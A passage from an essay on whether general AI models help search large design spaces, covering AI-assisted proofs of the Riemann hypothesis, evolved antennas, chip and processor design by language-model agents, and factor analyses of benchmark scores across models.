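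He released the proof only as Lean code, 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Claude's description of the proof in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it too unreadable to publish.

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. But a kernel cannot tell whether the statement at the top of the file is the real Riemann hypothesis. The verifiers therefore had to establish three things:

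- Every file compiles, and every step follows. A verifier named Sutherland ran the proof through several independently written checkers. One accepted it in 28 minutes, and another in just over three.
- The statement is the hypothesis as Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, defines it.
- The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly confirmed that the proof was correct. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

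### Search or understanding

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compared the proof to a volume in a library that holds every possible book, according to Hindustan Times. In this comparison, Alpöge had found the right volume. The Lean release is about 239 million bytes long, and a library of all files of that length would contain about 10^576,000,000 of them. Browsing could not find the proof among that many files, so some kind of knowledge must have guided the search. One possibility is Yudkowsky's "shallow mind", which combines a vast memory of simple proof patterns with a very deep search.

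The length of the code is weak evidence for this. Alpöge called the code "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

The models can do more than find counterexamples. If they mainly searched for objects, they should be especially good at disproving conjectures, because one counterexample is enough. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis both concern infinitely many inputs of the zeta function, so no single example could prove them.

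Still, whether a result is a proof or a counterexample doesn't tell us how a model found it. A long search through familiar lemmas can end in a proof, and a counterexample can contain a new idea. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 geometry problem. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week, humans had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

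Mathematicians' comments on how new the ideas are differ from proof to proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson relates that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said its proof contains a completely new construction.

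A comparison on matrix multiplication also suggests that OpenAI's model did more than refine known methods. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, and mathematicians try to prove that ω is as small as possible. For *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, published in August 2026, AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program that took about five hours per trial on one graphics processor. In October the record still stood at about 2.37, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, that cuts the work about fivefold if constant factors are ignored, though these are so large that neither method is practical. The two systems had different tasks and different computing power, so the comparison is only suggestive.

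In March, Tao had told an interviewer that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Nobody can yet say whether he was right. The difference between new ideas and new combinations matters less for the search-space argument than it does to mathematicians, because a model that combines results from distant areas already has to transfer knowledge between problems to recognise where each result applies.

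### Unpublished costs and failures

| Work | Attempts | Reported cost or computation |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, the 3,003-element solution | About 2 million programs | $800 to $1,400 |
| AlphaEvolve, a simple problem | Many runs with a cheap model | A few dollars for the language model |
| OpenAI, ten problems in August 2026 | Undisclosed | Roughly $2,000 |
| OpenAI, 372 problems in October 2026 | About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each | About three hours per solution |
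| Alpöge and Claude, the Riemann hypothesis | Six weeks of joint work | Undisclosed |

The August figure comes from OpenAI and is quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It covers the tokens needed to find the solutions, at the public price of a cheaper model. The three hours in October are an average for the problems the model solved, converted into reasoning time on OpenAI's public models. If each failed attempt took as long, counting the failures would raise the average to about 32 hours per solution, which is still remarkably little. The hardest problems took much more computing power. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann hypothesis.

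OpenAI has not published which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, and it released the model's reasoning for only ten of those it solved. A list of failures would help show whether the model fails where a new idea is needed or where the proof is merely long. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement of the Riemann proof did not name the version of Claude. Neither company has disclosed how much mathematics its model practised during training.

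This ability extends beyond one secret model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Alpöge, a public version of Claude reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results within 24 hours, without internet access or human help.

### General models in a field with exact checking

Step 2 of the argument holds throughout. The FunSearch experiments support step 3, which had looked weakest for theorem proving because trials take little compute and a computer can score them. In those experiments, 50 million random changes failed where a model with knowledge from other programs succeeded. A proof gives even less feedback along the way than a cap set does. So, as in Minecraft, running many trials does not remove the need for outside knowledge.

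Mathematics also offers better evidence for step 4 than Go or protein folding. In 2025 Georgiev and colleagues had to link three systems to produce a construction and a checked proof. AlphaEvolve found the construction, a reasoning model proved that it worked, and the specialised prover AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. A year later, models from the same families that write business software were producing both proofs and Lean code across the whole of mathematics. These models could not have learned the solutions from their training text, the way a model can learn the recipe for a diamond, because nobody had solved the problems before.

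But this doesn't show that the models succeeded because they were general. Exact checking lets developers train a model on as much mathematics as their budgets allow, so the models' skill may come mostly from training in this one field. Nobody has published a comparison with a mathematics-only system trained with the same computing power. The most famous result also depended on an expert who chose the approach.

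*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean. When a model proposes a drug or an alloy, researchers have to run an experiment and wait for the result, which is rarely as clear as a checked proof.

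## Engineering design: specialised optimisers and general models

The search-space argument began in engineering, with Yudkowsky's Corolla example, but engineering has nothing like Lean to certify a finished design. Design problems also differ in how much people decide before the search starts. Sometimes an engineer has already fixed the type of product, the variables and the score, and only has to find the best values. At other times a customer has little more than a rough idea of what they want, and someone has to work out the requirements, the concept and the parts. Specialised programs have been finding the best values for decades, while general AI models have only recently begun to turn rough ideas into working designs.

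### An evolved antenna

In 2003 NASA was preparing Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission with three satellites about half a metre across. Their antennas had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide, and send a strong enough signal over a wide range of directions. A contractor designed one by conventional methods. Working independently, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA’s Space Technology 5 Mission*, bred antennas with evolutionary algorithms, which apply mutation and selection to designs. One of these algorithms worked as follows:

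- The program describes one arm of the antenna as a series of commands, such as adding a centimetre of wire or turning by 30 degrees. The series can split, which gives the arm a branch.
- It builds the arm, makes three copies and sets the four arms at right angles around the centre.
- A simulator calculates the signal in steps of five degrees. The score combines the amount of signal that reflects back where the antenna meets the cable, the shortfall from the target strength, and the number of directions in which the signal is too weak.
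- The better designs in a population of 200 become parents of the next generation, with random changes to their commands.

A real antenna doesn't have the perfect angles of a simulated one. The program therefore scored each design several times, with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness. It counted only the worst score, so designs that needed perfect manufacture did badly.

A second algorithm used 12 numbers to describe an arm without branches. It worked with 50 designs at a time, replaced half of them in each generation and stopped after at most 100 generations, so one run tried at most about 2,500 designs. If each number could take 100 values, there would be 10^24 possible arms.

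The best antenna from the first algorithm met the performance requirements in a test chamber. Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote in a competition entry that the contractor's antenna had not. But Lohn and colleagues had explained in 2003 that the mission's managers were willing to accept the contractor's antenna because it came closer to a second specification, which was desirable but not compulsory. The comparison is clearer on a model of the satellite, where Linden, Hornby and colleagues reported an efficiency of 38% with two of the contractor's antennas and 93% with two evolved ones. They estimated that the evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's.

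### When the orbit changed

While the antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to work straight overhead. Four identical arms at right angles can't do this because their signals cancel out in that direction, so evolving more four-armed antennas would never have produced a suitable one.

The engineers saw the reason and switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they were hard to build accurately, and rewrote part of the scoring function. Within a month they had evolved a new antenna and built a prototype. The antenna went into space in March 2006, and Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

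Human experience had also narrowed the search from the start. The engineers chose four identical arms because they had designed wire antennas before. That design takes 12 numbers to describe, which allows 10^24 possible antennas, whereas four independent arms would take 48 numbers and allow 10^96. So even with a simulator that made trials fast, the project relied on outside knowledge, as step 3 of the argument would suggest for harder cases. However, people supplied that knowledge, and it came from their work on other antennas.

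### A wing with a billion cells

A specialised search can handle a much larger space of designs when each trial is more informative. Aage and colleagues, in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), used a supercomputer to design the inside of a full-size airliner wing. They divided the wing into 1.1 billion small cells, called voxels. If each voxel is either full or empty, there are about 10^331,000,000 possible wings.

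Their method, topology optimisation, is a refined form of hill climbing. A simple hill climber would need a separate simulation for every voxel, or more than a billion simulations to choose a single move. But one simulation of the loaded wing shows the strain in every voxel, and from this the program can calculate how much a little more material at any point would stiffen the wing. It therefore gets feedback on all the voxels at once, whereas Simon's burglar could test only one dial at a time. The program then moves material from where it adds little stiffness to where it would add the most, and simulates the wing again.

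The finished structure has details from tens of metres down to millimetres, and resembles the bone in a bird's beak, although nobody put any knowledge of birds into the program. Aage and colleagues estimate from a computer model that the wing would weigh 2% to 5% less than existing designs and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane per year. Finding the design did not require building and flying a series of wings, but the calculations do not show that a factory could make it at a reasonable price.

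### The dispute over chip placement

Designing a computer chip includes deciding where its large blocks of memory and circuitry go. In 2021 Google researchers described a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, that places the blocks one at a time. Its reward depends on an estimate of how much wire the layout needs and how crowded the chip becomes. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers.

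Researchers at UC San Diego rebuilt AlphaChip's method and reported in 2023 that older methods usually did better, including commercial software and simulated annealing, a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse design to escape local optima. Google objected that the rebuilt version had not been trained on earlier chips first and used far less computing power. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, so the system works, but whether it works better than the older methods is still in dispute.

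The objection about practice is the part most relevant to the search-space argument. If Google is right, prior knowledge makes a large difference even to a specialised system with a fast simulator. But this is knowledge of other chips, which a system that only places blocks can carry over to a new one.

### Rockets designed by language models

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested how far language models' broad knowledge helps with a design problem that people have already defined. The models chose a motor for a model rocket from a short list and set the rocket's dimensions, materials, fins, parachutes and launch angle. A simulator that had predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2% then calculated how the rocket would fly.

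In one task, the rocket had to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres, and scored points for low cost and a safe landing. In the other, it had to land as close as possible to a target 5.65 kilometres away. The models received the scoring formula in advance and the results of their earlier attempts. For comparison, one person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions had ten attempts at each task under the same conditions.

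Simonds also trained a small, 7-billion-parameter language model on each task by reinforcement learning, with the method DeepSeek uses for its reasoning models. The table gives the best scores out of 100.

| Designer | Altitude | Precision landing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | under 23 |
| o1 | about 69 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 75.7 | about 69 |
| Human expert | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

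On the altitude task, the untrained models Claude 3.7 and o1 scored 63 and 64 with their first designs, while the expert scored 44. But the expert then improved faster and reached the best human score on the fifth attempt. Claude 3.7 was still slightly below that score after 30 attempts. On the landing task, the expert passed 90 within five attempts, and no untrained model came close to that score.

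These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The small model's result is more useful because it separates two ways of using trials. It averaged only 2 out of 100 on the landing task at first, much worse than the others, but overtook the expert after about 3,000 simulated flights. The best rocket landed within 12 metres of the target. With a reliable simulator, practice on the task itself helped more than the broader knowledge of larger models.

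The expert, however, needed only five flights. In the benchmark, a motor costs between $65 and $1,250, so 3,000 real launches would use $195,000 to $3.75 million worth of motors. A student club could afford the expert's method but not the small model's. Step 3 describes this situation, which arises from the price of a trial, since the number of possible rockets is the same in both cases.

Simonds argues that the small model's prior knowledge of physics and engineering let it start from reasonable designs instead of exploring at random, and that ordinary reinforcement learning would have needed orders of magnitude more simulations. This is plausible, and VPT's failure to learn Minecraft from scratch supports it. But he did not test a learner without that knowledge, or a conventional optimiser, on the same rockets. A conventional optimiser might have done well, because the problem has only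 a few dozen variables and the score gives partial credit for near misses.

### A model pretrained on tables

MIT News' *A "ChatGPT for spreadsheets" helps solve difficult engineering challenges faster* describes a more direct test of whether outside knowledge shrinks a search. Rosen Yu, Cyril Picard and Faez Ahmed started from Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems where each trial, such as a crash test, is expensive. Like the program that predicted footbridge frames' scores, it chooses each test with a statistical model that it refits after every result. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and sometimes tests a design because its score is uncertain.

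With hundreds of variables, the repeated fitting takes too much computation. The statistical model also has to be trained from scratch on each new problem. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a model already trained on an enormous number of tables. This model takes the results so far as a new table and predicts the missing scores without further training. They also used it to estimate which variables matter most, so the search could concentrate on those. For example, a car may have 300 design variables, but its crash safety may depend mainly on a few, such as the size of the front crumple zone.

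On 60 test problems, including some about power grids and car crashes, the new method typically found the best solution 10 to 100 times as fast as five leading alternatives. The advantage grew with the number of variables. The method did not beat the others on every problem. One exception was planning a robot's path, and Yu suspects the training tables contained little that resembled this task.

This is good evidence that knowledge from outside a task can make a search much faster. But the figure doesn't measure how many trials the knowledge saved, because some of the gain may come from not having to refit the model after each trial, and some from concentrating on the important variables. The model has learned how columns of numbers tend to depend on one another. This knowledge is general enough to help with both grids and cars, but it can't be used to determine that a car needs a crumple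 zone, so somebody still has to choose which variables to include.

*LLM2TEA* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to bring more everyday knowledge into design. The language model evolves short descriptions, such as a car in the shape of some other object, and can combine descriptions from different fields, such as cars and aeroplanes. A shape generator turns each description into a three-dimensional shape, and a physics simulator scores it. More than 73% of the resulting designs performed better than the top 1% of those from the shape generator on its own. However, the generator on its own did not select for performance, so much of this gain may come from the evolutionary search rather than from combining fields.

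### A processor from 219 words

Designing a chip involves far more decisions than designing a model rocket. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a leading-edge chip costs over $400 million to bring to market and occupies a team of hundreds for 18 to 36 months. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at the start-up Verkor, whose system, also called Design Conductor, uses general language models as agents to design chips. They gave the system a 219-word document and a few tools, and 12 hours later it had produced VerCore, a simple but complete processor, down to the layout file a factory would need.

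The document specified the processor's overall form but left much else open. It required the RISC-V instruction set, which is an open standard, and a five-stage pipeline, with targets of 1.6 billion clock cycles per second and at most 1.5 cycles per instruction. The agents wrote and reviewed a design proposal, programmed and tested each part, and then ran whole programs on a simulation of the processor. After each instruction, they could compare the simulated processor's behaviour with that of Spike, an existing reference simulator written by people.

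This comparison gives much more guidance than a pass or fail because, as with the wing, a good simulator shows where the design is failing. In one test, the third value that VerCore stored was wrong. The agents traced the error to a jump instruction. After the jump, the processor should have discarded the instructions it had already fetched, but it carried them out. The agents could correct that part without changing the rest.

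The agents also built several versions of the processor in full to see which was fastest. They worked out for themselves a way to shorten a delay after branch instructions, which the designers of the early MIPS processor had also used. VerCore reached 1.48 billion cycles a second, slightly below the target, and performed about as well as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that it had not yet been manufactured and had been tested only in simulation. The layout follows an academic model of a modern production process.

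Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that much depended on the document. Without the line about cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also sometimes tried to redesign the pipeline when a simpler fix would have been enough. They concluded that experienced chip architects would still have to guide such a system.

### From a concept instead of a specification

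Critics pointed out that complete RISC-V designs are available online, so the language models had probably seen some in training. Krishna and colleagues dismissed this objection but still addressed it with a harder task in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). They asked an improved version of the system to design a chip that speeds up TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory as it writes. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant.

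The request to Design Conductor was about a page long. It specified the target chip, the clock speed and the number formats, and suggested where the new circuit might sit, but left the circuit's architecture to the system. After 80 hours the system had a layout with 5,129 arithmetic units that ran at the required speed in the design software. Much of the work was explaining small numerical differences from the reference program, since any of them could have indicated a fault. One difference did come from a faulty formula, which the agents replaced with a more accurate one. The full test with a language model covered a context of only 64 tokens, because longer contexts would have needed too many servers.

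This makes it very unlikely that the system was copying a finished design. The method was new, but its components, such as multipliers, pipelines and memory controllers, were familiar, so the models could draw on extensive existing knowledge of chip design. Krishna and colleagues found that the main bottleneck had become the time people needed to review the results.

### A device without human edits

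In November 2026 OpenAI reported an experiment that covered more kinds of engineering. As a side project, two employees had GPT-6 Astra design a device for talking to OpenAI's coding agent. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*, the model defined the functional requirements, designed the case and internal supports, selected the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software. The design took less than a week, and an outside manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

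The two employees guided each round of changes and checked the results, though they did not edit the model's files, according to Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*. The first design was not ready to manufacture. It ignored some tolerances and some limits of the available machines, and it lacked details needed to assemble the parts. OpenAI revised it several times before the manufacturer could make it.

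Tests on other designs show similar weaknesses. BenchCAD 2.0 has 100 confidential tasks that require a model to reconstruct parts, assemblies and circuit connections from drawings or other views. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference design. In October, Astra scored 0.59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41. The models could usually draw a part but often put it in the wrong place. In assemblies that scored zero, between 83% and 96% of the part types had the correct shape. In a clamping mechanism, Astra placed all 36 jaws 22 millimetres from where they belonged. On a board with 101 components, it joined the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply and the ground into a single connection, which would make the board useless.

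These weaknesses may not last. According to Diario TI, OpenAI reported that a newer internal model scored 0.875 on the same benchmark. But the tasks have a known correct answer, so a high score does not show that a model can choose a good design when there is no known answer to reconstruct.

Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) reports that Astra scored 69.3%, with a margin of 10 points, on a benchmark of electrical engineering work run by the developers of a circuit design tool for AI agents. In 2024, Hackaday had concluded that engineers might as well do such work by hand. It now considers quick prototypes feasible, but a board for mass production has to handle every unusual condition and pass strict tests and reviews by several engineers.

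OpenAI is also working with the carmaker Mazda. A model generates variants of a car's front end, simulates the airflow and adjusts the shape to reduce drag. Mazda's engineers then judge the results on styling and development cost. The model handles the measurable part, and people make the decisions for which there is no simulator, including what buyers will find attractive.

### Where trials remain slow

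Step 3 applies only where trials are scarce, and within one project some kinds of trial can be scarce and others plentiful. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a simple processor while a person set the goals, proposed directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. They tested designs in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The project recorded 115 simulations, 40 complete FPGA layouts and only 4 runs on the physical board. Each stage filters out designs that are not worth testing at the next, which takes more resources.

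The last stage is far more expensive for a commercial processor. The masks for printing a chip with the newest technology cost over $30 million, by Krishna and colleagues' estimate, and a fault that appears after manufacture may require a new set. At that price, nobody can search for a design by manufacturing and testing one candidate after another. Designers have to find almost every fault before manufacture, and checking often takes over half of a chip's development budget. They can do this because people understand digital circuits well enough to simulate them almost perfectly.

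Machines with hot, moving parts are harder to simulate. In 2026 MIT gave undergraduates four weeks to design a small jet engine with AI assistants, then build and test it. The winning team got its engine to run. Professor Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, told MIT News (*Can AI build a jet engine?*, 2026) that AI can speed up such work substantially, but that engineering judgment remains decisive. The slowest step was manufacturing rather than design or analysis. Every team worked with AI, so the competition can't show how the students would have done without it. But it does illustrate how manufacturing limits the number of trials, since designing faster helps little while the next engine is still being built.

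Testing a part can take years even after it has been made. Suppose a brake part must fail less than once in a million uses. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, an engineer needs about three million uses in a row without a failure. One test rig that applies the brake once a minute would take 5.7 years, and any significant change to the part would mean restarting the test. Because parts wear, one that survives its first million uses may still fail in the next million.

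Engineers get around this by using many rigs, or by testing under heavier loads and calculating how long the part would last in normal use. But that calculation requires knowledge of how the material wears under different loads, which comes from earlier tests on other parts. This strongly supports step 3, because the designer can't learn about wear by trying out thousands of complete cars and has to bring the knowledge to the task. Most of this knowledge again comes from the same field, however, so a model that had read everything about brakes would lose nothing important by not having read about poetry.

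### General models with specialised tools

OpenAI's device supports step 4 more than the antenna or the wing does. One model handled requirements, mechanics, electronics and software, where a decision in any one affects the others, as when a larger battery needs a larger case. Specialised optimisers could improve each part once it existed, but none of them could decide which parts the device should have. The NASA engineers faced a similar decision when the orbit changed, because their algorithm could search any family of antennas they gave it, but they had to find the right family themselves.

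An ensemble of specialised design programs might still do this, but only with a coordinator that had enough knowledge of each field to divide the work and reconcile the results. As with other ensembles, the coordinator would be quite general.

Current systems already work somewhat like this. Design Conductor uses ordinary layout software for the exact placement of circuits, and the model in the Mazda project relies on an airflow simulator. Yu and colleagues put their pretrained model inside a classic optimisation method. In these projects, the general model has taken over some of the engineer's work without replacing the specialised tools, contrary to what some forecasts based on the argument would suggest.

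Knowledge from other tasks can also mislead. Engineers describe circuits in Verilog, which looks like an ordinary programming language. But a program runs its lines one after another, while the parts of a circuit all work at the same time. Krishna and colleagues saw models confuse the two. In one case, Design Conductor reasoned that a circuit would become faster if fewer lines of code depended on each other. Timing reports from the layout software eventually corrected such errors, but this took extra time and computation. Krishna and colleagues blame the large amount of software in the models' training, and expect the problem to disappear once AI companies train them on more chip design.

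## Whether abilities rise together in current AI models

If a general core capability carries knowledge between tasks, as step 4 of the argument holds, models that do better than others at one demanding task should usually do better at other demanding tasks too. Researchers can check this by comparing scores, because hundreds of language models have now taken the same tests. A few impressive engineering projects alone would not be enough to establish the pattern.

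### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence, explained this. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of such quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. Four of their tests had these correlations:

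| | Word problems | Maths knowledge | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths knowledge | 0.80 | | |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

If one factor influences the first three tests and they have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.825 for word problems, 0.97 for maths knowledge and 0.825 for European history reproduce all three correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in models' scores on that test that the factor explains. Here the shares are 68%, 94% and 68%, or 77% on average.

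A single factor can often fit the correlations among three tests perfectly, so the fourth test provides the first real check. A loading of 0.81 for US history roughly fits its correlations with the two maths tests. But the correlation between the two history tests should then be the product of their loadings, 0.81 × 0.825, or 0.67, and it is actually 0.97. The history tests must share something beyond the general factor, perhaps knowledge of history or practice with long passages of text.

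Several studies use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

### One factor, many possible causes

Suppose three companies each buy separate training data for maths, law and programming, and nothing a model learns in one field helps in another. The smallest company's model scores 30% in every field, the middle company's 50% and the largest company's 70%. Across the three models, the correlation between scores in any two fields is 1 and a single factor explains all the variance, but that factor reflects only the size of each company's budget.

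The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any general skill. If a thousand small skills vary independently from model to model, and each test draws on a random 73% of them, any two tests will have about 73% of their skills in common. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.73, which is the average Ilić and Gignac found. Thomson's account resembles the ensemble hypothesis, in which general ability comes from combining many narrow methods.

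Step 4 therefore predicts a common factor, but finding one is weak evidence for step 4 because the factor could also reflect a model's size, the computing power used to train it or the breadth of its training data.

### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and removed those that were too similar to one another. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. They had also expected separate factors for reasoning, maths, reading and knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call the general factor "artificial general intelligence".

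Later studies used other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks, and all ten loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five main tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind its capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks.

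| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. With five tests, the first component would explain at least 20% even if the tests had nothing in common, and similar tests give a higher percentage than varied ones. Epoch AI's tests are the most varied, ranging from graduate-level science questions to operating a computer, and its percentage is the lowest. However, Epoch AI filled the many gaps in its data with estimates based on the scores of similar models.

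AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even when the benchmarks test different subjects. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

### Removing time and size

Newer models are better at almost everything, which inflates the correlations between test scores. Epoch AI warns that this effect is strongest when benchmarks cover many years with few scores. Krakauer measured the effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so models that are good for their date in one subject still tend to be good for their date in others.

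Krakauer also argues that the common component has weakened as companies specialised. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. But each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

Once the common component is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative. This would happen even without the trade-off Krakauer infers, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like measuring each score against the model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

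Model size is another possible cause. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

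Kearns considers the dominant factor in such studies largely a proxy for model size. In his data, this factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom, the factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36%. But rescaling without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split is not evidence that the original factor reflected size.

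Another of Kearns's results suggests that model size is not the only thing linking scores on different tasks. Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers could compress many benchmark scores into a few components and use them to predict performance on new tasks. Kearns tried this by leaving out one task at a time and predicting its highest scores. Predictions from five components had an average squared error 59% lower than predictions from the number of parameters alone, so the components must capture something useful about a model besides its size. That could be the quality or amount of its training data, which the analysis did not control for.

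### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Its evidence for the contingent world is the second component in its data. Models that score high on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at interpreting video and at the hardest maths. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic focused on coding agents and that this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

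The component was only borderline significant, and the weakness it revealed did not last: Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Anthropic has not disclosed how much mathematics Claude practised in the meantime, so the improvement is consistent with either world.

### Capability and generality

Even a perfect common factor would not show that any model is general. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on a picture test than on a law test. The models still rank in the same order on both tests, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Factor analysis compares models with each other, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. It also can't use a test that every model passes or every model fails, because the scores do not vary.

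The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo avoids this problem by measuring two properties of an individual system. Its capability is how much it can do in total, across all levels of difficulty. Its generality is how consistently it succeeds on everything up to a certain level of difficulty. For example, suppose there are ten fields with ten tasks each, ordered from easy to hard. One system completes the five easiest tasks in every field, and another completes all ten in five fields and none in the rest. Both complete 50 tasks, so their capability is equal, but the first is far more general.

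AlphaZero's chess network would rate high on capability at chess but very low on generality across fields. Step 4 is about generality, whereas a rising benchmark average mostly reflects capability. The result also depends on how difficulty is judged, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a model.

### Training on mathematics or code

A more direct way to look for a shared ability is to change what a model practises and see what else improves. Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere did this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). Compared with pretraining on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, while performance on code rose about twelvefold. Some of what the model learned from code was useful elsewhere, but most of the benefit was in programming.

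Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models trained to reason. Most that did well in maths had not improved correspondingly in other fields. Huan and colleagues then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone, in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains well beyond maths, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks.

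The second experiment is better evidence for a shared ability than any correlation between benchmarks, because budget and size were the same in both cases. It fits the theory that reinforcement learning strengthens habits useful in many tasks. But such transfer is not guaranteed. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage greatly improved its maths but did little to improve its responses to general requests.

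### Language models in control of robots

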